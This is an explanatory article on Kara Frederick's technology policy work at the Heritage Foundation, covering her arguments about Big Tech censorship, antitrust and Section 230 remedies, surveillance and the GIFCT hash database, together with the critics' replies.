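# Kara Frederick's technology policy work at the Heritage Foundation, 2021 to 2025

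## Career before Heritage, the directorship and the move to the White House

Kara Frederick is an American technology policy analyst who worked from 2021 to January 2025 at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, and directed its Tech Policy Center. She then joined President Donald Trump's White House staff. Before Heritage, she was a counterterrorism analyst, first for the US Defense Department and then for Facebook, and a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank on defense and foreign policy. At Heritage, Frederick made three main arguments: that large technology companies suppress conservatives and need new legal limits, that surveillance tools introduced for one purpose come to be used for others, and that the United States must set the terms for artificial intelligence before China does.

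Frederick uses "Big Tech" to mean Alphabet (the owner of Google and YouTube), Amazon, Apple, Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) and Microsoft, plus other companies with large influence on public debate, such as Twitter, TikTok, Snap and Netflix. This is broader than the usual meaning. The test seems to be influence over what people see and discuss more than revenue, since Twitter was never close to Apple's size and Netflix does not carry users' posts. Content moderation means a platform's decisions to remove, label, demote or keep what users post, and to suspend accounts. Demotion leaves a post up but shows it to fewer people, which is much harder for a user to notice than a deletion.

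### Defense, Facebook and CNAS

Frederick has a bachelor's degree in foreign affairs and history from the University of Virginia and a master's in war studies from King's College London. According to the biography that the U.S. Congress published in April 2024, she spent six years as a counterterrorism analyst at the Defense Department and deployed three times to Afghanistan in support of special operations forces. She also briefed the assistant secretary of defense for special operations and low-intensity conflict and served as a liaison to the National Security Agency. She was also a senior intelligence analyst for a Naval Special Warfare command, part of the Navy force that includes the SEALs. The biography has no dates for these jobs, and it is unclear whether the six years include the naval one.

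Frederick probably moved to Facebook in June 2016, the date beside the company's name in the financial disclosure she filed for the White House job, which is available on ProPublica's page *Kara Frederick*. She led the Regional Intelligence Team at Facebook's headquarters in Menlo Park, California, and helped create and lead the Global Security Counterterrorism Analysis Program. When the Heritage Foundation (2021) announced her hiring, it said she had "led counterterrorism programs at Facebook". The later wording, that she "helped create and lead" a single program, is more modest and more precise.

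Judging by its name, the program appears to have analyzed terrorist threats as part of the company's security operation, but neither Heritage nor Congress published more detail. The biographies list no role for Frederick in writing the rules on what users may post or in ruling on political speech. This matters for her later arguments because she wrote about Facebook as a former insider. An analyst of terrorist threats would know a good deal about how the company investigated dangerous users, but would not necessarily have seen how it handled a disputed post by an American politician.

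After Facebook, Frederick became a fellow in the Technology and National Security Program at CNAS, which moved her from intelligence analysis to public argument. She worked on data privacy, digital surveillance and "high-tech illiberalism", roughly the use of new technology by governments to control their populations, and wrote reports on surveillance, disinformation and AI. After she joined Heritage, her biographies described her focus as "Big Tech" and emerging technology policy, a description that emphasized American companies. Frederick also lectured for two years on technology and international affairs at George Washington University's Elliott School. By 2024, she had testified before both chambers of Congress.

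### The Tech Policy Center

The Heritage Foundation, founded in 1973, claimed more than half a million members when it opened its Center for Technology Policy in 2020. In the launch announcement, it promised policies that followed its usual principles, including free enterprise and limited government. Frederick later argued for new legal limits on private companies, a position somewhat at odds with those two principles.

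The center belonged to Heritage's Davis Institute for National Security and Foreign Policy. Its first director, Klon Kitchen, had been national security adviser to Senator Ben Sasse of Nebraska before joining Heritage in 2018. He had since become known for his work on Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, which he called an extension of the Chinese government. Kay C. James, then Heritage's president, said the center would look for ways to use emerging technologies for national security and economic well-being. It would also work on protecting the personal data that companies and governments collect, and on guardrails for the ethical use of AI. The announcement did not mention censorship by social media companies.

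Heritage put more emphasis on censorship by the next change of director. In *Lora Ries to Lead Heritage's Center for Technology Policy*, released on February 4, 2021, James said that Americans wanted solutions on "everything from Big Tech censorship to confronting China's growing use of technology". Ries, who took over from Kitchen, was a homeland security specialist and a former acting deputy chief of staff at the Department of Homeland Security. Censorship was not a new subject, since James Carafano, a Heritage vice president, pointed out in the same release that Kitchen had worked on it too.

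Ries had been in the job about ten weeks when Heritage announced two new research fellows, Frederick and Dustin Carmack, on April 15, 2021. Heritage gave the same two reasons, Big Tech censorship and China's "increasing cyber aggression", and the hires' backgrounds fit them well. Carmack had just been chief of staff to the director of national intelligence, and before that to two Republican congressmen, John Ratcliffe and Ron DeSantis. He knew cybersecurity and election security. Frederick knew surveillance and had worked at one of the companies Heritage was accusing of censorship. Carafano gave a more political explanation, saying that conservatives needed "a powerful voice" in technology policy and that Heritage meant to supply it.

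Frederick listed one post at Heritage on her disclosure form, director of the Tech Policy Center from May 2021 to January 2025, but the start date is almost certainly too early for the directorship. Ries was director in April 2021 and was welcoming Frederick as a research fellow. Frederick's title is research fellow in technology policy on a speaker page for a 2021 event, *Kara Frederick*, and in the Road Map, her February 2022 report on "Big Tech's totalitarianism". The earliest dated notice that lists her as director is America's Future's *Tech Policy with Kara Frederick* (2022), for an online event on May 24, 2022.

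The promotion came between February and late May 2022, and Heritage does not appear to have announced it. The most likely explanation for the date on the form is that Frederick listed her last title with the dates of her whole employment. She was the center's third director, after Kitchen and Ries, and held the job for a little under three years.

Frederick wrote much of the center's best-known material, some of it with younger colleagues, including Jake Denton, who had graduated from American University in 2021, and Daniel Cochrane, who stayed on after she left. The Heritage Foundation's page *Kara Frederick* lists two long reports after the Road Map: "Big Tech's National Security Red Herring", from October 2022, and "TikTok Generation: A CCP Official in Every Pocket", from March 2023 (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). The later entries are all shorter pieces, including one on AI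 and China from October 2023. All three entries from 2024 concern children and the internet.

Frederick was still writing about the older subject in October 2024, when she and Cochrane asked in The Daily Signal, a news site that Heritage founded, whether the FBI was still colluding with technology companies to interfere in elections. Another article there, written with Joel Thayer, proposed a way to protect children online that would survive a constitutional challenge.

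Television and press comment also took up a good part of the job. *Kara Frederick in the News*, a record kept by the National Security Institute at George Mason University's law school, where Frederick was a visiting fellow, lists six items between March 21 and April 17, 2024. They include two Fox Business interviews about the platform X (formerly Twitter), a Fox News interview about the privacy of "incognito" browsing, and a Heritage statement praising the government's antitrust action against Apple. That is a wide range for one month, and it suggests that the center worked at least as much through quick public comment as through research.

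### The White House post

Frederick worked for the Trump-Vance transition team, and in January 2025 the administration picked her as senior policy advisor to one of the White House deputy chiefs of staff. The annual staff list that the White House (2025) sent to Congress lists Frederick, as of July 1, 2025, as a special assistant to the president and an advisor to the deputy chief of staff for policy. That deputy was Stephen Miller, who was also the homeland security advisor.

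A special assistant holds the lowest of three ranks among presidential aides, below assistants and deputy assistants, and does not need Senate confirmation. Clark Milner, who had the same title as Frederick in Miller's office, covered domestic policy. Frederick covered national security, which is closer to her first career than to her directorship at Heritage. The staff list had a separate official for AI, David Sacks, the "AI and crypto czar".

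Miller became White House chief of staff in November 2026, and Caleb Orr took over as deputy chief of staff for policy. Frederick still held the national security post in that office in December 2026. No detailed public account of her work there exists. Aides at this level mostly give advice in private, so a resemblance between the administration's technology decisions and something Frederick wrote at Heritage is not enough to show that she was responsible for them.

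Denton joined the government at almost the same time. In February 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, made him its chief technology officer, as Godoy reported for Reuters. In December 2025, almost a year after Frederick's departure, more than a dozen staff resigned from Heritage to join a group founded by former Vice President Mike Pence, as McCammon (2025) reported in *A rift in MAGA has top Heritage Foundation officials leaving to join...*.

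### The center after Frederick

Wesley Hodges took over as acting director. The Daily Signal's page on him lists him as acting director of the Tech Policy Center, while the Heritage Foundation's page lists him as acting director of the Center for Technology and the Human Person. Compact's page on him also uses the new name, above an August 5, 2025 article in which Hodges and Cochrane set out a federalist approach to AI policy. The present center looks like the old one under a new name, since it has the same acting head and at least one of the same writers, though Heritage does not seem to have explained the change.

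The name does signal wider interests. Emma Waters, a policy analyst, had written for The New Atlantis against technologies that "hack" human nature, including surrogacy, smartphones and euthanasia. The magazine's page *Emma Waters* lists her under the old center's name. The plans James announced in 2020 included little about medicine or the family.

Heritage took about seventeen months to find a permanent successor, naming Bret Swanson on June 1, 2026 (Heritage Foundation, 2026). Swanson had run Entropy Economics, a technology research firm, since 2008 and had co-founded the technology research program at the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank. His background is in economics and business, while all three earlier directors came from national security. In March, Heritage had also brought in Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, as a visiting fellow (Heritage Foundation,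 2026).

The center's early position on AI kept much of Frederick's distrust of large companies. In *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, Dorsey (2025) argued that Congress should not bar states from regulating AI unless it first passed federal standards. Dorsey reasoned that China's government can order people to use AI, while Americans have to be persuaded to trust it. In survey figures Dorsey cited, 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, saw AI products as more beneficial than harmful. Dorsey therefore argued that removing state safeguards would slow adoption and hurt the United States in the race that the companies said they wanted to win. As a historical warning, Dorsey pointed to Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online services from most liability for what their users post.

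Three weeks after Swanson's appointment, the center published an agenda, *Technology and the Human Person* (2026), that is warier in tone about legislation than Frederick's reports. It predicts that AI will change the world more than computers, the internet and mobile phones combined, but warns of "an urgent temptation to propose something—anything" in response. A single paper is weak evidence that the center has changed course.

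## The case against Big Tech and the remedies proposed

In *Combating Big Tech's Totalitarianism* (2022; "the Road Map"), Frederick argued that a few companies control what Americans can read and say online and use that control against conservatives. She also argued that government officials press these companies to remove posts, and that companies that comply act as agents of the state. She concluded that Big Tech needs new legal limits because the law should restrain private power over speech as it does government power. The paper's passages on surveillance and children support the same conclusion.

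Heritage promoted the report in harsher terms. In the press release, *Heritage Calls for Sweeping Reforms to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2022), Heritage's president, Kevin Roberts, called Big Tech "the enemy of the people". Frederick was milder in the same release, saying that corporations have no right to undermine the values and rights of the republic that enriched them.

### The evidence

Frederick based the first step of her argument on the companies' size and market position. In *Now Is the Time for Conservatives to Combat Big Tech’s Totalitarianism* (2022), a short version for The Daily Signal, she called them "global oligopolies", meaning a few firms that dominate a market with limited competition.

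As evidence for the second step, she collected dozens of cases and several tallies. YouTube, for example, suspended Senator Rand Paul in August 2021 after he cited studies that questioned cloth masks. The Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the press, calculated that Twitter and Facebook censored Republican members of Congress 53 times as often as Democrats.

Her best evidence came from internal Facebook documents obtained by The Wall Street Journal, which showed that after the 2016 election the company built two tools that reduced the reach of right-wing sites. Facebook's researchers estimated that without the tools Breitbart would get 20% more traffic, The Washington Times 18% more, Western Journal 16% more and Epoch Times 11% more. These figures are more than anecdote, but they do not show why Facebook built the tools.

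The survey evidence is weaker. In one poll, 52% of Americans thought social media companies had interfered in the 2020 election by suppressing a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop. That result measures opinion about the decision and is weak evidence of its effect. In another survey, one in six Biden voters said they would have voted differently had they known of such stories, but people are poor judges of what they would have done.

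For the third step, Frederick quoted Jen Psaki, President Biden's press secretary, who said in July 2021, "We're flagging problematic posts for Facebook that spread disinformation". Within a month, Facebook removed 12 people whom the White House blamed for 65% of the anti-vaccine misinformation on its platform. Frederick also relied on a lawsuit by Rogan O'Handley, a conservative commentator. A California state election office reported one of his posts to Twitter in November 2020. Twitter labeled the post, penalized his account and permanently suspended it the following February.

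In both episodes, a company acted after officials asked it to, but neither episode shows that the company had no real choice. Courts require something close to that before they treat a private business as an arm of the state. A federal appeals court rejected O'Handley's claim in 2023.

The fourth step is more a moral claim than a legal one. Frederick wrote, "Governments are not the only actors capable of encroaching on Americans' individual liberties." Because the First Amendment restrains only government, she needed new statutes to reach private companies.

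### How Parler went offline

Parler, a social network popular with conservatives, was the most downloaded app in Apple's store in early January 2021. A service like this depends on several layers of technology. App stores distribute it to phones. Beneath them, cloud hosting companies run the servers that hold its posts and accounts, and internet service providers carry its traffic.

After the January 6 attack on the Capitol, Google and Apple removed Parler from their app stores over the weekend and Amazon suspended its hosting on Sunday evening, according to Allen (2021), in *What You Need to Know About Big Tech’s Crackdown on Trump, Parler*. The app store removals stopped new downloads, but people who already had the app could still use it. The loss of Amazon's servers took the whole service offline. Parler returned, but by February 2022 it had not reached 4% of the users it had gained just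 before the removals.

Parler is the strongest example in the Road Map. Its founders had built their own platform, as defenders of content moderation often tell unhappy users to do, but they still needed Apple, Google and Amazon to reach anybody.

Frederick went further and called the removals collusion, arguing that three companies had acted within about 48 hours to eliminate a competitor. The timing is weak evidence of an agreement, since the same riot and public pressure could have led each company to act on its own. The motive is also doubtful, because none of the three ran a social network much like Parler. Twitter and Facebook did, but they had no part in the removals.

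### The 21-to-1 claim

Frederick also wrote that Twitter had suspended 21 "conservative" users for every liberal. The figure came from *It Isn't Your Imagination*, a 2019 Quillette article by Richard Hanania, then a research fellow at Columbia University. Hanania and two assistants searched conservative and liberal news sources for prominent, politically active people and groups that Twitter had suspended. They found 22 that had expressed a preference in the 2016 presidential election. Of these, 21 had supported Donald Trump and one, the actress Rose McGowan, had supported Hillary Clinton. Twitter had suspended McGowan for posting a private phone number.

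The 21 include David Duke, a former Ku Klux Klan leader, the white supremacist Richard Spencer and the American Nazi Party. Techdirt's *Does Twitter Have An Anti-Conservative Bias, Or Just An Anti-Nazi Bias?* (2019) has the full list, which contains almost no mainstream conservatives. The reasons in Hanania's data include violent threats, harassment, doxxing (publishing someone's private details) and "pro-Nazi tweets". Hanania counted Trump supporters but called them "conservatives" in his article's title and argument. Frederick repeated the label in the body of her report, though an endnote explains how Hanania classified the accounts.

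Hanania had an answer to the obvious objection that these accounts simply broke the rules more often. Suppose that the two camps have equal numbers of prominent users, that Trump supporters break the rules *r* times as often and that Twitter enforces them evenly. Each suspended account then has a probability *q* = *r*/(*r* + 1) of belonging to a Trump supporter, and the chance that at least 21 of 22 do is

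*q*²² + 22*q*²¹(1 − *q*).

If both sides break the rules equally often, the chance of a result this lopsided is about 1 in 180,000. If Trump supporters break them four times as often, the chance is just under 5%, the usual cutoff for statistical significance. Hanania thought that a fourfold difference "doesn't seem credible" and concluded that Twitter was probably biased.

The arithmetic is right, and it shows that luck is a poor explanation for so lopsided a list. But separating bias from behavior requires an independent measure of behavior, and Hanania had only an intuition. If one side broke the rules ten times as often as the other, the chance of such a list would rise to 39%. The formula also treats the 22 accounts as unconnected, though five of them belong to two people. Spencer ran two of the other entries, the National Policy Institute and Radix Journal, and Jared Taylor edits American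 Renaissance, which is listed separately. Because Hanania looked for suspensions that made the news, the list provides very little evidence about ordinary users.

Hanania's comparison of individual cases is more persuasive than the ratio. The journalist Sarah Jeong had posted dozens of hostile messages about white people and kept her account. When the conservative activist Candace Owens copied some of them and replaced "white" with "Jewish", Twitter suspended her until she deleted them. The two sets of messages were nearly identical, though this is only one case.

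Mosleh, Yang and colleagues later measured behavior directly in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Nature, 2024). They studied 9,000 Twitter users from October 2020, half of whom had shared a pro-Trump hashtag and half a pro-Biden one. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, according to MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024). The imbalance Frederick complained of was therefore real, and this study documented it far better than her own source did.

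The Trump group had also shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites. That held when politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites instead of professional fact-checkers. The difference happens to match the one Hanania found incredible, though sharing a poor news source is not harassment and does not necessarily break a rule. The study shows that a neutral policy against misinformation could produce unequal suspensions, but it does not rule out that Twitter was also biased.

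In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) found a smaller gap on X, formerly Twitter. They used Community Notes, which treats a post as misleading only if a diverse group of users agrees that it is. The program flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats.

Frederick's remaining argument is about the rules themselves, which can be bad even if a company enforces them evenly. In 2021 she objected that platforms had suppressed the theory that COVID-19 leaked from a Wuhan laboratory, which later became a respectable view. When Reason, a libertarian magazine, covered the Nature paper, it expected its readers to object in a similar way to the word "misinformation". The complaint is reasonable, but the 21-to-1 ratio doesn't support it.

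### The remedies

Frederick's antitrust proposals begin with tougher enforcement of existing law. She would have the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission examine past and future mergers and investigate whether companies collude on content moderation. Joint action like the removal of Parler would be illegal, as price-fixing is, without a court having to weigh its effects.

Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft would also be banned from favoring their own products on platforms that competitors depend on, a practice called self-preferencing. Google, for example, could no longer tie its phone operating system, app store and search app together. A company also could not act for both buyers and sellers of online advertising. Frederick suggested a possible threshold of $3 billion in annual revenue and 300 million monthly users, taken from a draft bill by two House Republicans.

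Frederick also wanted Congress to write the consumer welfare standard into law and make clear that it covers free services. The standard judges business conduct by its harm to consumers, mainly through price, quality and innovation. Defenders of a free social network can argue that it doesn't harm consumers because it charges them nothing. Frederick wanted officials to develop the argument that lost access to political speech and the exploitation of personal data are also harms. Counting lost access to political speech would be a large change, because courts can estimate an overcharge, but there is no agreed way to measure the harm from a missing post.

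Section 230 generally shields online services from liability for what their users post. Someone defamed in a tweet can sue its writer but generally cannot sue Twitter. The law also protects companies that remove material in good faith because they consider it obscene, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". Frederick would take protection away from companies that remove, label, promote or demote posts because of viewpoint, including when they do so under rules against misinformation. She would make exceptions for specific content.

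Frederick did not make clear whether a company would lose protection only for the decision in question or for everything its users post. If it lost protection only for that decision, a suspended user could sue but would still need a valid claim, such as breach of contract, and most terms of service give the company wide freedom to remove posts. If it lost protection for everything, one biased decision could expose it to lawsuits over millions of unrelated posts, a threat that would be far more effective but also far more dangerous to small sites.

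Under Frederick's proposal, executives would be personally liable for fraud and breach of contract. If a company advertised itself as neutral, its board members and managers would each sign a statement that it was neutral. Frederick took the idea partly from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made chief executives certify their companies' accounts. Prosecutors could bring criminal charges in egregious cases of fraud. A company could avoid much of this liability by never claiming to be neutral.

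Companies would also file quarterly reports with the Federal Trade Commission, partly open to the public, on their algorithms, moderation decisions and use of data. The Road Map's fallback, if they do not become more transparent, is for Congress to consider treating them as common carriers, businesses such as telephone companies that must serve everyone on equal terms. This is the most drastic of the speech remedies. A separate proposal would bar officials from pressing platforms to remove lawful speech and deny immunity to officials who did so.

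Frederick had asked for much less two months earlier. Her December 1, 2021 testimony to a House subcommittee, *Holding Big Tech Accountable* (Frederick 2021), concentrated on Section 230. She wanted Congress to strike the words "otherwise objectionable" and to reconsider the law at least every seven years. Neither is among the Road Map's recommendations. The testimony also covered transparency, appeals and lawsuits over broken promises, but it did not propose an antitrust program, personal liability for executives or a common-carrier rule. The hearing was about legal immunity, which may explain some of the difference. She called the changes a bare minimum, so the Road Map was probably more an expansion of her plan than a change of mind.

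### The free-market objections

The sharpest criticism came from people who usually agree with Heritage about economics. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the First Amendment bars the government from silencing people or forcing them to publish. On this view, Facebook violates nobody's freedom of speech by removing a post, because the writer can speak elsewhere. Frederick answered that private monopolies can violate liberties too. Parler's case gives her some support, because its users lost their alternative when it went offline. But her answer does not remove the constitutional problem, because a law that punishes a company for its choices about speech is still government action.

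Cato also found the definition of Big Tech vague. It includes Netflix but leaves out Wikipedia and Disney, whose main streaming service had almost 120 million subscribers. Frederick did set some limits. An endnote excludes companies such as IBM and Qualcomm, which do not shape public debate, and the self-preferencing ban names five firms. Those limits work tolerably well for antitrust but fail for Section 230, where she wrote that her proposal covers every "interactive computer service", a term Cato pointed out includes a personal blog with 12 readers.

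The blog's owner would have to host spam, pornography and beheading videos or risk liability for any posts they failed to remove. Frederick's promised exceptions might cover the worst of this, but she did not list them. In *The Heritage Foundation Wants To Break the Internet*, published in Reason, Lancaster (2022) made the point using a church as an example. A pastor may remove atheists who interrupt a sermon, but under the proposal the church's website would have to keep their comments or lose its liability protection. Frederick would let a site limit itself to one subject, but the site would have to stay neutral within that subject, so the exception would not help the church.

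Lancaster agreed that some of the cases in the report were troubling, including the suppression of the laptop story, but corrected Frederick's history. Frederick had written that Section 230 "enshrined" Facebook and Google's claim to be neutral conduits. Congress passed the law in 1996, before either company existed, to encourage websites to moderate. Cato added that Section 230 has never covered a platform's own words, so anyone defamed by a Twitter fact-check could already sue.

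On antitrust, Cato accused Frederick of abandoning the principle that economic rules should be the same for everyone. It also argued that she had not defined the markets these companies were supposed to monopolize, and that she wanted to write the consumer welfare standard into law while banning practices that usually benefit consumers. Frederick had already explained in her report why the remedies single out technology companies. They apply "narrowly and specifically" so that they do not become a precedent for wider intervention. She acknowledged "costs and risks" but did not estimate them.

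*“Khanservatives” Are Wrong About Big Tech*, a 2024 article from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, criticized conservatives who had adopted the views of Lina Khan, Biden's antitrust enforcer. It argued that if Google is biased, separating YouTube from it would leave two companies that may be just as biased. ITIF also warned that future Democratic administrations would inherit any stronger powers and use them for their own causes. Frederick's limits on which firms the law covers would not prevent this, because they do not control who enforces it. ITIF's claim that antitrust action helps China is part of a separate dispute.

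### The case on television

Frederick's television interviews were simpler than her reports, judging by the titles the National Security Institute recorded. On Fox Business in April 2024, she called X "the last remaining free speech platform for everyone". Elon Musk had bought the company eight months after the Road Map came out, so the platform she had criticized most often for suspensions became her favorite without any of her remedies being applied. Critics could fairly call that a success for the market, although it depended on a purchase by one of the world's richest people.

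On August 28, 2024, Frederick told Fox Business that censorship was "full steam ahead" despite Mark Zuckerberg's "confession". The Meta chief executive had just accused the Biden administration, in a letter, of pressing the company to censor COVID-19 content (Pringle, 2024, *Zuckerberg blasts Biden administration for pressuring Meta to censor COVID content*). The letter supports Frederick's claim about official pressure, but Zuckerberg also promised to resist such pressure in future, which fits less well with "full steam ahead". He described the disputed decisions as choices "we made", and a White House statement also said that companies should make "independent choices" (Fortune, 2024).

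In October, Frederick and Cochrane stated as fact in The Daily Signal that the FBI had worked with Facebook and Twitter to suppress the laptop story. After Trump's election, Frederick told technology executives on Fox News that the "enforcers are coming to town".

### What courts and Congress have done since

The main test of Frederick's claim about government pressure was Murthy v. Missouri, named after Biden's surgeon general. Masnick, writing from a critic's point of view, recounts in *murthy v. missouri* that a Louisiana judge barred many contacts between officials and platforms in July 2023. An appeals court reversed most of that order, and the Supreme Court threw out the rest in June 2024. The justices found that the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning that they had not shown the kind of injury that would let them sue, and did not decide whether the pressure was constitutional. The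 ruling was therefore narrower than Axios (2024) suggested when it reported that the Court had upheld the government's ability to discuss removals with platforms.

In April 2026, a court found that Trump administration officials had acted unconstitutionally by pressuring platforms to remove speech, according to Techdirt's *Court To Bondi* (2026). The ruling, issued while Frederick was working for Trump, supports the principle behind her proposed ban on official pressure.

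Moody v. NetChoice, decided on July 1, 2024, is a more serious obstacle to Frederick's plans. The case concerned Florida and Texas laws restricting how large platforms moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent the disputes back because the lower courts had not properly analyzed the challenges to the laws as a whole (Bomboy, 2024, *Supreme Court sends major Internet case back to the lower courts*). Frederick fairly described the outcome when she told Fox News that the Court had "kicked the can" down the road.

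The Court's reasoning was less neutral and favored the platforms. Fitzhenry (2024), in *Supreme Court Gives Ominous Forecast for State Laws Regulating Social Media*, an article for the conservative Daily Signal, reported that at least five justices considered a feed such as Facebook's to be a "distinctive expressive product". Kosseff (2024), in *In NetChoice Cases, SCOTUS Reaffirms Limits to Government Intervention With Online Speech*, read the decision in much the same way. If arranging a feed is protected expression, a common-carrier rule that forces companies to treat every viewpoint equally will probably fail, at least for feeds. Removing Section 230 protection from companies that discriminate by viewpoint would face a similar challenge. App stores and cloud hosting may be different because they do not arrange posts into a feed, so Parler's removal from those services could be easier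 to address by law than suspensions on Twitter.

Antitrust enforcement has gone further, mostly without the new rules Frederick proposed. In August 2024, a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, which showed that existing law could reach a service that is free to users. In September 2025, the judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser but barred exclusive contracts and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. A second judge ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolized two markets for the technology behind online advertising, a business that Frederick had singled out. Both judges based their rulings on ordinary harm to competition, and neither treated the loss of political speech as an injury to consumers.

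Congress did less. By the end of 2025, it had adopted none of Frederick's proposed changes to Section 230.

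## Surveillance, privacy and children online

Frederick's argument about surveillance starts with tools that few people oppose. In the Road Map, she described technology companies building systems to find images of child abuse, adapting them to foreign terrorism and then turning them on "domestic extremism". She expected that last category to grow until it covered ordinary conservatives. She saw China, where the state uses such tools to control its population, as the extreme case. Her argument rests on the practical point that a company with the software, staff and habit of searching for one thing can search for another with little extra effort.

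### The hash-sharing database

Frederick wrote that counterterrorism teams at one of the five largest companies had modeled their work on an older child-safety program and borrowed know-how and staff from it. She did not name the company in the text, though she had worked in counterterrorism at Facebook.

Technical evidence also supports this step. Technology companies share a database of digital fingerprints ("hashes") of known terrorist files, which lets them find copies automatically. The database belongs to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which large technology companies formed in 2017. The database supports PhotoDNA, a program that Microsoft first developed to find child-abuse images (GIFCT, 2021).

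The main program for images, PDQ, shrinks a picture to a small grayscale copy and converts its pattern of light and dark into a string of 256 bits. To compare two pictures, software counts the positions at which their strings differ, a number called the Hamming distance. A resized copy differs from the original in only a few positions, while two unrelated pictures differ in about half. The calculation doesn't depend on what the picture shows, so the same program would find copies of a beheading video or a campaign poster. What it finds therefore depends on who may add to the list and under what rules. The method only finds copies of known files, so it cannot recognize a conservative opinion in a new post.

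Until 2021, a member company could add a hash to the database only if it had removed the image or video as terrorist content and the producer was on the United Nations Security Council's sanctions list. The only exceptions were for attackers' own footage of a few shootings, such as the 2019 attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. By July 2021, the database held hashes of about 320,000 images and videos, 93% of them tied to the UN list. In practice, that meant groups such as al-Qaeda, the Taliban and the Islamic State.

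That month, GIFCT announced three additions to its database: attackers' manifestos, publications carrying a terrorist group's branding, and web addresses flagged by the organization Tech Against Terrorism. GIFCT's main example was the Christchurch killer's manifesto, which the gunman who murdered 23 people in El Paso later cited as an inspiration. The old rules had excluded the manifesto because the killer belonged to no listed group and the document was a PDF. GIFCT also wanted to correct a bias, because a human rights assessment had found too much focus on Islamist material in the database and too little on white supremacists.

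Frederick described the change as adding "right-wing" content in one passage and "right-wing extremism" in another. Only the second description is fair, because none of the three categories covers mainstream conservative speech. A match also does not require a company to remove anything, since each member reviews the file under its own rules.

But her concern had some basis. Culliford (2021) reported for Reuters that the new material would include content from the Proud Boys and the Three Percenters, two American far-right groups. The Daily Caller News Foundation pointed out that Canada had designated both as terrorist organizations but the UN had not. The United States has no equivalent list of domestic groups, so a Canadian decision could now influence what American companies searched for. GIFCT asked whether it should one day keep a list that went beyond governments' lists, which would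 remove an outside check. Emma Llansó of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warned that mistaken removals would become more likely as the database grew.

GIFCT reported that it had delivered the expansion (GIFCT, 2021). It says its later rules are still based on both who produced a file and what kind of violent behavior the file involves. Such a list can widen further, but those criteria do not cover the "average conservative organizations, users, and speech" that Frederick said companies were beginning to target.

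Her other evidence for that claim was more about the word "extremism" than the database. Facebook had tested warnings about extremism on users who, she wrote, had engaged with popular conservative accounts. In 2021, the National School Boards Association asked the White House to treat some threats by parents at school meetings as domestic terrorism, and a whistleblower said the FBI then gave such cases a "threat tag". These episodes show officials and companies using the term loosely, but not anyone using the counterterrorism database against parents.

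### Apple's plan and the Chinese example

Apple announced in August 2021 that it would check photos on users' phones for known child-abuse images. Other companies generally searched files after users uploaded them to the companies' servers. Apple's software would have compared photos with digital fingerprints of the known images on the phone, just before uploading the photos to its iCloud storage service, and an employee would have reviewed an account after about 30 matches. Frederick called the move to personal devices "a sea change" and predicted that the system would eventually search other files.

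Apple never carried out its scanning plan. It postponed the plan in September 2021, the month Frederick gave for its announcement, and dropped it in December 2022. In 2023, Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's head of user privacy, said that scanning for one type of content would open the door to bulk surveillance. Frederick had made a very similar argument, as had privacy advocates on the left and right. The episode supports her view that the tool was dangerous, but it counts against the idea that each step toward surveillance leads to the next, because public objections stopped this one.

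Frederick used China as her example of where surveillance could lead. In Xinjiang, a policing system combines biometric data, such as face images and voice samples, with records of behavior to pick out people for possible detention. Elsewhere in China, social credit programs put people on blacklists that can prevent them from getting loans, traveling or being promoted. She directly compared the United States with China in a Daily Signal article, "Sleepwalking Into a Chinese-Style Social Credit System".

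The American example in the Road Map is much milder. Facebook used machine learning to identify users at risk of suicide and alerted first responders, which had led to more than 1,000 visits by 2018. Frederick acknowledged that this was perhaps laudable but noted that a post on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, could prompt a police visit for other reasons. The technology is similar, but the two countries differ in who can order a visit, for what reasons, and whether a court can stop it.

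### The Fourth Amendment reply

The Cato Institute agreed with Frederick about this danger but proposed a different remedy. It argued that if police search social media too freely, the answer is to restrain the police rather than regulate the networks. The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, but courts have generally held that it does not cover information people volunteer to third parties such as Google or Facebook. Cato wanted that doctrine changed, and the Supreme Court had already narrowed it in 2018 by requiring a warrant for long-term records of a phone's location.

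Cato's remedy addresses the government's side of the problem more directly than Frederick's does. She wanted companies to obtain consent before sharing data with third parties, but allowed for "possible exceptions for law enforcement and national security authorities", the same bodies whose access she feared. However, a warrant rule would not stop a company from searching its users' files for its own purposes, and the police cannot obtain data that a company never collected. The two remedies would therefore work better together than either would alone.

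### What Frederick recommended at CNAS

Before joining Heritage, Frederick recommended a transfer of methods much like the one she later warned against. In *How to Defend Against Foreign Influence Campaigns*, Frederick (2018) proposed using counterterrorism techniques against state-sponsored disinformation and wrote that they "can be applied directly". She suggested that companies could copy the hash-sharing partnership and build a bank of phrases common in disinformation campaigns, so that software could flag them for human review. She wrote approvingly that Facebook and Google were already lowering the rank of content that outside fact-checkers had rated false.

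She expanded the argument in CNAS's *The New War of Ideas* (2019), where she called for a permanent industry group, modeled on GIFCT, to work toward common standards for what counts as disinformation. She also proposed that social media companies lend analysts to joint teams with the intelligence agencies. Frederick warned against a "blind transfer" of counterterrorism practices because they might not suit the fight against disinformation, but she did not raise the risk that they would spread to Americans' political speech. She wrote that some lessons were important enough "to be repurposed for a different battlefield". Three years later, she used the word "repurpose" to describe what Big Tech was doing to conservatives.

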